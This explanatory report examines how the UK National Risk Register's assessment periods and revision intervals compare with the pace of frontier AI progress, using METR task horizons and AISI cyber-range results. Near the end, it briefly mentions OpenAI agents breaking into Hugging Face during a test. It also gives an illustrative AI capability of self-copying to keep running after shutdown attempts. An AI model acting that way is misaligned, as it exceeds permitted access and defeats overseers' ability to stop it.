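# Assessment periods in national risk registers and the pace of AI progress

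## What period does a national risk assessment cover, and how often is it revised?

A national risk assessment is a government's ranking of the emergencies that could seriously harm its country. Officials list possible events (floods, pandemics, power failures, terrorist attacks, wars that involve allies), judge how likely each one is and how bad it would be, and use the results to decide what to prepare for. The preparations include stockpiles, trained response teams and exercises. Officials can only judge how likely an event such as a major flood is over a stated period. Governments mostly choose a period of a few years, and they issue a new edition every few years.

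The United Kingdom is a good case study because it publishes its method. Its central document is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which the UK government (2025) describes as its single authoritative account of the most serious acute risks to the country and its interests overseas. The NSRA is classified, but since 2008 the government has also published a National Risk Register (NRR) for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The NRR is now the public version of the NSRA. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and lists 95 risks, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

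Floods and power cuts change slowly enough to suit this schedule, but artificial intelligence may not. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, measures their progress by task horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. The doubling time is how long a measured quantity such as the task horizon takes to double, and for frontier AI it has been a matter of months. Transformative AI is a broader and vaguer term for AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its arrival is hard to forecast directly, so forecasters ask about narrower stand-ins, such as a system able to do nearly any job that a person can do from a desk. Two forecasts that use different stand-ins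 are therefore forecasts of different things.

A national risk register could miss a fast rise in frontier AI capabilities between two editions, or leave out transformative AI because its likely date falls after the years the register covers. Whether either happens depends a good deal on how officials rate a risk and over what period.

### How the UK rates a risk

The Cabinet Office coordinates the NSRA, but each risk has an owner, the department that deals with the subject day to day. The energy department, for instance, leads on a national power outage. The owner judges the impact of the risk and the likelihood that it will occur "within the next two to five years", according to the Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (July 2026).

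Officials' guidance for an earlier round of the NSRA, which the UK government (2024) disclosed to the public inquiry into COVID-19, set criteria for including a risk. There had to be a credible possibility that the risk would occur in the next two years, which in general meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. An attack could instead qualify if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable to it. The event also had to be a civil emergency in the legal sense or a serious threat to national security, and have consequences serious enough to be a major challenge for responders.

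One in 100,000 is a low threshold. The lowest likelihood band on the government's current scale runs up to 0.2%, which is two hundred times higher, though over a longer period. A scenario could therefore qualify without being probable, as long as officials could assess it. Scenarios that did not qualify went onto a list of "risks under review", either because their likelihood was too low, because a more likely risk already had much the same consequences, because the description was too specific to assess, or because there was not enough evidence to assess the risk at all.

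Once a risk is included, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. It is not a forecast. The scenario keeps departments from comparing the mildest version of one risk with the worst version of another, and it gives planners something specific to plan for. In the 2026 register, for example, the river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The pandemic scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population.

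The owner then scores the scenario's impact on seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic cost, loss of essential services and damage to international relations. These scores give a single impact rating from 1 to 5. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020), the top level corresponded roughly to more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or more than £10 billion in economic losses.

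Likelihood is also scored from 1 to 5, based on the percentage chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. A score of 1 means less than 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25%, and 5 means more than 25%, so each step is roughly five times as likely as the one below it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the percentage for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they combine judgements of hostile actors' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one figure. Both kinds of risk then go on the same matrix of impact against likelihood. The pandemic scenario scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact in 2026, which means that officials estimate a 5–25% chance of it within five years.

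Panels of outside experts from industry, charities and universities, each with an independent chair, challenge the results by looking for inconsistencies and pointing out where the evidence is thin. Every score also has a rating of how confident officials are in it.

The government picks scenarios that together represent the kinds of damage the country might suffer, rather than trying to capture every risk, and builds general capabilities (for mass casualties or a long loss of power, for example) that would be useful whatever the cause. A risk may therefore be missing from the matrix because another entry already represents its consequences. Under the earlier guidance, the NSRA also scored only single events. Departments noted which risks could share a cause or make each other worse, but nobody scored several risks happening at once.

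### Acute and chronic risks

An acute risk is a discrete event that would need an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that erodes security, the economy or ways of life. The government's standard examples are climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in which infections evolve to survive treatment.

Earlier rounds of the NSRA covered both acute and chronic risks. Under guidance released through the inquiry, departments were to describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a specified time, which made it possible to score risks that are not single events. The 2020 register accordingly plotted antimicrobial resistance and serious organised crime on its matrix. Officials removed chronic risks from the NSRA in 2022 and from the register in 2023. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA), first published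 in July 2025, now covers them separately.

The terms "acute" and "chronic" describe the form of the harm and the kind of response, so a chronic risk may be doing damage today and an acute one may be twenty years off. The documents' titles can suggest that "acute" means near and "chronic" means distant, but the Cabinet Office writes only that chronic risks "generally, but not always" play out over a longer timeframe.

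AI poses both chronic and acute risks. In 2023 the Cabinet Office gave it as an example of a chronic risk but noted that advances in AI also have implications for acute risks. In the 2026 guide, the UK government again lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" among its examples of chronic risks, and says that AI can make cyber attacks, which are acute risks, faster and easier to launch. Each time departments update the NSRA, they must also show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to acute events. So a slow loss of jobs to AI would belong in the CRA, and a sudden AI-driven failure of the payments system would in principle belong in the NSRA.

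### How far ahead, how often, how old

People who cite a risk register often confuse its assessment period, revision interval and publication lag. The assessment period is the length of time ahead for which the register rates a risk's likelihood. The revision interval is the time between editions, and the publication lag is the time between assessing a risk and publishing the assessment.

The 2020 register's assessment period did not fit its publication schedule. Officials completed the NSRA behind it in 2019. They included a risk if it could plausibly occur within two years, but they scored the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards for the next year only. The UK government's page for the *National Risk Register 2020* (2020) gives its publication date as 18 December 2020, at least fifty weeks after officials completed the assessment. The year covered by the percentages was then almost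 over, if not already over. COVID-19 had arrived in the meantime, and the government left it off the matrix as a live emergency and gave it a separate case study. The next register did not appear until August 2023, more than a year and a half after the two-year window had closed.

A planner can safely keep using an expired rating for river floods, because if the chance of a severe flood is 2% this year, it will be about 2% next year. An old rating misleads when the risk has changed since it was assessed.

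The next edition was more timely. Departments finalised the NSRA in autumn 2022, and the UK government published its *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) nine to eleven months later, in August 2023. Its ratings for attacks covered two years, so they expired in autumn 2024, a few months before the January 2025 register replaced them. Its ratings for accidents and natural hazards covered five years and were still valid when the new register came out.

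A published rating covers the whole time until the next edition only if its assessment period is longer than the publication lag and the revision interval combined. The two most recent UK revision intervals were about a year and a half each, so a two-year assessment period allows a lag of about six months, which is shorter than the lag of the 2023 edition.

Governments can shorten the revision interval in two ways. In a rolling review, officials update an assessment continuously or at short fixed intervals instead of producing occasional full editions. In an event-triggered review, they reassess risks when a defined event occurs, such as an incident or an AI model crossing a capability threshold. The UK has moved in this direction. The NSRA is now what the government calls a dynamic process, in which departments reassess risks more regularly, and the UK government's *National Risk Register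 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on it. As a result, a single edition may now contain judgements made at quite different times.

In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering, the UK's national academy for engineers, to review the method of the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The academy's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* lists as a principle of good practice that the timetable for assessing a risk should depend on how sensitive the risk is to technological and social change, rather than on a standard interval for all risks. Under this principle, AI should be assessed on a different timetable from earthquakes.

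### The UK's changing assessment period

The longest period the UK has used in the NSRA is 20 years, in the first edition in 2010. The government already had a classified National Risk Assessment of civil emergencies. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* explains that the first NSRA built on that approach, extended it to 20 years and added overseas risks. Ministers sorted the results into three tiers by likelihood and impact. The four risks in the top tier were terrorism, cyber attack, a major accident or natural hazard, and an international military crisis. Ministers described these as the highest priorities "over the next five years", so even this assessment looked 20 years ahead but set priorities for five. AI was not among the 15 risks in the tiers.

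The public register covered a shorter period than the NSRA, which looked out to 20 years. The UK government's *National Risk Register for Civil Emergencies* (2013) and *National risk register of civil emergencies* (2017) both covered five years. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) sets out the method for the edition in between. At that time, the register summarised the older National Risk Assessment, which included about 80 types of event that were reasonably likely to happen within five years. Officials kept about 40 more on a reserve list. They judged the capability of attackers "now and, as far as possible, over the next 5 years". The matrices did not include longer-term trends, such as technological advances, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

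The period shrank in 2020, when the register became the public version of the NSRA and covered two years. In 2023 the UK government lengthened it to five years for accidents and natural hazards but left it at two for attacks. Officials presented this as a move to longer timescales, which was true compared with 2020. Compared with 2017, the period for hazards was the same and the period for attacks was less than half as long. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) and the July 2026 edition keep the same split.

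| Edition | Published | Time since previous edition | Assessment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11 July 2013 | under 2 years | 5 years |
| 2015 | 27 March 2015 | 20 months | 5 years |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2 to 3 years | 5 years |
| 2020 | 18 December 2020 | about 3 years | 2 years to qualify; likelihood for 1 year |
| 2023 | August 2023 | 32 months | 5 years (non-malicious), 2 years (malicious) |
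| 2025 | 16 January 2025 | 17 months | 5 years (non-malicious), 2 years (malicious) |
| 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 18 months | 5 years (non-malicious), 2 years (malicious) |

Three editions came before these, in August 2008, 2010 and 2012, making ten in all. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), agrees with this total, as it counts the 2023 register as the eighth. Ten editions in just under 18 years is an average of one every two years. The gaps widened to around three years on either side of the pandemic and have since fallen to about 18 months. "Revised every few years" fairly describes the UK's record as a whole but somewhat understates how often it has revised the register recently.

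Comparing scores across these editions requires care because the 2020 matrix showed the chance of an event in one year, while the 2023 matrix showed the chance over two or five years. A hazard could therefore move to a higher column without having become more dangerous. The same caution applies within a single edition, since a score of 4 means a 5–25% chance over two years for a cyber attack and over five years for a storm.

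### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

The common summary of these practices is that governments look two to five years ahead and revise their assessments every few years. Other assessments partly support this summary.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers the next five years and examines infectious diseases and other health emergencies in more detail than the national register. The United States first assessed its national risks in 2011 and updated the assessment in 2015, estimating risks over three to five years. In the Netherlands, the network of research institutes that prepares the national assessment rates likelihood over five years and published editions in 2016, 2019 and 2022.

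Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection estimates how often natural and technical hazards will occur, in the form "once in so many years", and rates deliberate attacks by how plausible they are. A frequency has no cut-off date, so the Swiss diagram can show an event expected once in 500 years without officials having to decide whether it falls within a window of two or five years. This method assumes that the rate will hold steady, which suits earthquakes better than new technology.

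Two European Union laws set how often governments must report or repeat their risk assessments, but neither specifies how many years ahead an assessment must cover. Decision 1313/2013, which set up the scheme for member states to help each other in disasters, requires governments to send the European Commission a summary of their risk assessments every three years. Directive 2022/2557 concerns critical entities, which are organisations that provide essential services such as energy, transport and water. It required each government to assess the risks to those services by 17 January 2026 and to repeat the assessment at least every four years.

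| Assessment | Assessment period | Editions or required interval |
|---|---|---|
| UKHSA, health risks to the UK | 5 years | "2025 edition", published June 2026 |
| United States, national risks | 3 to 5 years | 2011, 2015 |
| Netherlands, national risks | 5 years | 2016, 2019, 2022 |
| Switzerland, disasters and emergencies | None for hazards (frequency) | 2015, 2020 |
| EU civil protection rules | None set | Every 3 years |
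| EU critical entities rules | None set | At least every 4 years |

Governments that state an assessment period usually choose five years. Arguments that risk registers are short-sighted rely mostly on the two-year period, but in this group only the UK uses it, and since 2023 it has done so only for attacks. The second half of the summary is more accurate. Governments normally revise their assessments every three to five years, and the UK's recent interval of 18 months is the exception.

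### Why governments look only a few years ahead

Much of the case for a short period comes from the needs of the people who use the assessment. Emergency planners have to work out from each scenario how many people will need shelter, for how many nights, and with what equipment. The UK method supports this by having departments enter the likelihood and specific impacts of their scenario in a spreadsheet. Officials can fill it in for a storm, but for an event fifteen years away involving technology that does not exist yet, most of the entries would be guesses of little use to a planner. The UK government decided to drop chronic risks from the register in 2023 for the same reason, as it wanted to make the register as usable as possible for people who prepare for and respond to emergencies.

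This is a good argument for definite scenarios but a weaker one for a particular number of years, because some preparations take longer than the assessment period. A flood barrier or a new vaccine plant may take most of a decade to build, and officials who consider only the next two years may conclude that nothing they could build would be ready in time. The Royal Academy of Engineering had a similar concern when it asked that reviews of risk encourage long-term planning. It also advised basing decisions mainly on impact and preparedness, with less weight on likelihood. The choice of period would matter less to a government that followed this advice.

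In 2023 the government gave accidents and natural hazards a five-year assessment period, explaining that it could assess them with confidence over a longer time. In its 2026 guide, it explains that it keeps the period for attacks at two years because malicious threats "can change much more quickly". This is reasonable, because officials can learn a lot from past storms about storms in four years' time. It is much harder to know what a hostile government or terrorist group will want by then, or what weapons it will have, and the three judgements used to assess the likelihood of an attack (intent, capability and vulnerability) can all change within months.

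Still, the two-year limit is a choice about how much uncertainty to accept. From 2013 to 2017, the register covered five years for both attacks and hazards. Officials dealt with the uncertainty about attacks by looking at attackers' capability as far ahead as they could. They also used a separate matrix for attacks and warned readers that its scale was not directly comparable with the one for hazards.

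A short assessment period spares officials from guessing at intentions four years ahead, but their guess about the next two years goes out of date just as quickly, and only a revision can correct it. If threats change quickly, that is a reason to shorten the interval between revisions at least as much as the assessment period. Between 2020 and 2023, the UK had a short assessment period but did not revise its assessment at short intervals.

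The present rule also assumes that malicious risks change faster than others. This made sense when the fast-changing risks came mostly from hostile people and the rest came mostly from weather and worn-out machinery, but the risk of AI accidents can also change quickly. The two-year period covers criminals who use an AI model to attack a hospital. If an AI system disabled the same hospital without an attacker, that would count as an accident, and officials would assess the risk over five years because they believe they can judge accidents confidently that far ahead.

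## How much can AI change between two editions?

The UK published one register in January 2025 and the next in July 2026. Measuring AI progress over those 18 months requires a test that works for both weak and strong models. Most tests soon become unsuitable because the best models score close to perfect, and the results no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. METR's task horizon has no top score, which is one reason forecasters rely on it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article critical of the measure.

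### How METR measures the task horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check the result of each task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable timings, so it uses experts' estimates. The current set dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228.

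The AI model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools and run commands. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

P = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^k)

Here T is the time a skilled human needs for a task, P is the model's chance of completing it, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the task horizon. When T equals H, T / H is 1 and the chance of success is one half. METR also reports an 80% task horizon, which is shorter because the model has to be more reliable.

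A two-hour task horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not, as people often assume, to how long the model works on its own. The model usually finishes faster than a person would, and it may still fail some two-hour tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

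### From one hour to sixteen

Anthropic makes the Claude models in the table below, and OpenAI makes o3 and GPT-5. The figures up to November 2025 come from METR's January 2026 release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Date | Task horizon (50%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
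| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026, when METR posted the result | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

A rise from one hour to 16 hours in about 15 months is four doublings, or one every a little under four months. A rate based on only two points can overstate the trend, so METR fits a line through all the leading models. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. The January 2026 release gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since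 2024.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, as it reported that month in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The January figures for the later models are therefore somewhat too high. But at one doubling every four months, growth offsets a 20% reduction in about five weeks, so the correction hardly affects the estimate of how much AI can change between two editions.

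The confidence intervals are a bigger problem. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, and an increase that large would take over 14 months at the same pace. The uncertainty about this one model is therefore nearly as large as the progress between two UK registers. The trend across many models is more certain, with an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023.

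METR is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. It now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable, so the Mythos Preview figure is best read as a minimum. The journalist Timothy Lee had already warned in April 2026 that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, in his newsletter article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

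METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some capabilities and weaker results on work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

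### Cyber tests and a broader index

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier AI, measures one of the most relevant capabilities by timing people and models on a separate set of cyber tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the doubling time for these tasks at about eight months. By May 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to under five months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also found that the newest models were ahead of even that trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% task horizons.

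AISI also runs more realistic tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated company network, or cyber range. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

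AISI's Zero Energy cyber range represents a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

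AISI noted that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result shows a large advance over models from earlier in the year, but it does not measure how often the models would succeed against real companies.

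A third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers a wider range of skills by combining scores from many benchmarks. Its scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 14 points a year, the index would rise 21 points in 18 months, which is about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

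Three groups of testers using different tasks have therefore all found fast progress since 2024. Their shared weakness is that nearly all their tests have answers a computer can check, which is the kind of work AI developers find easiest to train models on.

### The growth between two registers

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Over 18 months, a doubling time of four months gives 4.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 23. A doubling time of seven months gives about 2.6 doublings, or a factor of about 6.

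| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's cyber tasks, estimate of December 2025 | 5 times | 180 times |
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 6 times | 380 times |
| 4 months | Recent readings, rounded | 23 times | 33,000 times |
| 3 months | METR's trend since 2024, rounded | 64 times | 1 million times |

Measurements from the same months fit the faster estimates better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a month after the January 2025 register, and METR posted its result for Mythos Preview two months before the July 2026 one. The task horizon grew at least 16-fold between the two models. Over those 15 months, it would have grown 13-fold with a four-month doubling time and only 4-fold with a seven-month one.

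By the same calculation, the UK cut the time between editions of its risk register by almost half, but faster progress in AI offset the gain. The government took 32 months to replace the 2020 edition, when the task horizon was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 24 between editions. The government replaced the January 2025 edition in 18 months, when the horizon was doubling about every four months, which gives a factor of about 23.

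A factor of 23 means that a model can do tasks that take a person 23 times as long. It does not mean that AI became 23 times as dangerous or 23 times as capable in general, and the same multiple can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent increases are more impressive than the earlier ones because they happened in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

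The five-year column in the table is arithmetic, not a forecast. A 380-fold increase from 16 hours would produce a model that can do about three years of one person's work as a single task. A 33,000-fold increase would bring that to about 260 years, and METR could never time a person on such a task. The results for doubling times of four and seven months differ by a factor of less than 4 over 18 months but by a factor of 86 over five years, because any error in the doubling time compounds with every doubling.

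The doubling time itself may also change. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown in its data, but notes that a curve that later levels off looks much like exponential growth at first. Progress could also speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Even a small change in the doubling time would greatly affect total growth, and halving it would square the growth factor. At one doubling every two months, 18 months would bring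 512-fold growth.

Even forecasts for a single year have gone wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest task horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March the leading model's horizon was already about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts felt "much too conservative". Officials who rate an AI risk over five years have to forecast much further ahead.

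### How a register ages

A reader can work out how much of a rating's assessment period is left:

remaining period = assessment period − publication lag − time since publication

The 2023 register had a publication lag of about ten months, so its two-year ratings for attacks had only about 14 months left when it came out. The next edition replaced it 17 months later, about three months after the period those ratings covered had ended (24 − 10 − 17 = −3). The five-year ratings for accidents and natural hazards still had about 33 months left (60 − 10 − 17 = 33). Readers would need a date for each risk to do this calculation for later editions, because officials now reassess risks at different times.

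A rating can also go out of date well before its period ends. In January 2025 the accident ratings still had 33 months left, which would reassure someone planning for floods. But anything those ratings implied about AI accidents dated from autumn 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT (30 November). GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a task horizon of three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes, a 17-fold increase in less than two years. It is therefore useful to measure the age of a judgement about AI in doublings of the task horizon as well as in months.

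One could object that officials are supposed to take progress into account. Someone rating the chance of a cyber attack over the next two years should consider the tools attackers will have during those years. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, but an official who had foreseen this correctly would not need to change the rating when it happened. Ratings become outdated when AI makes progress that their authors did not expect.

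The Jakarta Post reported that the speed of progress had surprised AISI, which is better placed to follow it than almost any other part of government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, responded to the Zero Energy result with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to Help Net Security, he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely to be out of date.

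Haigh was writing for organisations in general and did not mention the NSRA. But if the government followed his advice, it would have to review its cyber judgements once they were about a year old, well before a two-year assessment period ended.

### Does harm follow capability or deployment?

These calculations cover what models can do in tests. The most serious objection to using them is that AI harms a country only through what people do with it, which changes much more slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, in which people change how they work and organisations change their structures and rules. Adoption takes time however good the models are. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully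 from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise production around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that counting users can exaggerate adoption. In one survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers there demand more evidence before they let AI take over a task. If they are right, a register that is 18 months old may still describe the country's exposure to AI fairly well, even if the models have changed a great deal.

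Survey data suggest that businesses are adopting AI more slowly than its capabilities are improving. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is an increase of about a fifth in eight months. With a four-month doubling time, the task horizon would have quadrupled over the same period, whereas adoption at this pace would take more than two years to double. A stronger test result may not speed up adoption much. When METR posted the result for Mythos Preview, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

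Models also do worse at real work than at METR's tasks, even in the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% task horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's real-world task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

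METR accepts much of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people, background knowledge and results that no computer can score. It also says that an eight-hour task horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

In real work, though, OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March, and its rate on longer tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the change may come from staff giving the agents different tasks. The Census figures also count a firm the same way whether it uses AI once a fortnight or all day. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. OpenAI is not a typical employer, but its figures show how quickly use can grow once an organisation has adopted AI.

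### Harms that need only a few users

The diffusion argument works well for harms that depend on how many people and institutions use AI. A faulty model can disrupt the payments system only after banks have put it in charge of payments, and large job losses require employers to reorganise. Officials can see both developments coming, and they have time to revise a register if adoption rises by four percentage points in eight months.

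A cyber attack needs only one capable attacker. The victim need not have adopted AI, and a criminal group has no regulator to satisfy and can tolerate a tool that fails half the time. Cost is also a small barrier if a run like those in the Zero Energy test costs a few hundred dollars. AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post. An attack may not even have an attacker in the usual sense, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

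This reply to the diffusion argument has limits. Haigh warned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, but causing a national emergency would take much more than breaking into a company. Defenders also have AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix the flaws first. That advantage depends on defenders acting quickly, and Haigh's advice to patch within hours rather than days suggests that many do not.

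Developers' safeguards also delay misuse, because the public versions of the strongest models refuse many requests for help with attacks. The delay ends when somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without those safeguards. Haigh cited an AISI estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and expected them to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. If the UK keeps to its recent interval of 18 months, it will publish its next register in January 2028.

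## How does the length of the assessment period change the likelihood given to an AI catastrophe?

If the UK keeps its present rule, officials rating AI risks for a register in January 2028 will look ahead two years for attacks, to about 2030, and five years for accidents, to about 2033. The likelihood of a flood grows roughly in proportion to the length of the period, but the likelihood of a catastrophe that depends on an AI capability nobody has built yet grows faster. The AI catastrophe can therefore seem less likely than the flood over a short period and more likely over a long one.

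### Constant risks and two-stage risks

Take a serious chemical leak that has the same chance of happening every year. The chance of at least one leak during the assessment period is:

P = 1 − e^(−λH)

Here H is the period in years, λ is the yearly rate, and e is a constant, about 2.718. When λ × H is small, P is very close to λ × H. A rate of 0.5% a year therefore gives a likelihood of about 1% over two years and 2.5% over five.

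An AI catastrophe may be possible only after somebody builds a model with a capability that today's models lack, such as the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. Let r be the yearly rate at which that capability arrives, and h the yearly rate of catastrophe once it has arrived.

Over a short period, the chance that the capability arrives is about r × H. If it does, it will on average arrive halfway through, which leaves H/2 years for the harm to follow. The chance of harm in the time left is about h × H/2. Multiplying the two chances gives:

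P ≈ r × h × H² / 2

Doubling the period doubles the likelihood of a chemical leak but quadruples the likelihood of this kind of AI catastrophe.

The approximation is too high for long periods, because the capability can only arrive once and because the chances can't keep adding up past 100%. The exact formula, which works whenever r and h differ, is:

P = 1 − (r × e^(−hH) − h × e^(−rH)) / (r − h)

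The table below uses the exact formulas with r = 10% and h = 2%. These rates are illustrative, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. The scores follow the UK register's likelihood scale, from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%).

| Assessment period | Constant risk (0.5% a year) | Score | Two-stage AI risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 2 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 years | 1.0% (just under) | 2 | 0.4% | 2 |
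| 5 years | 2.5% | 3 | 2.1% | 3 |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 3 | 6.9% | 4 |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 25 years | 12% | 4 | 26% | 5 |

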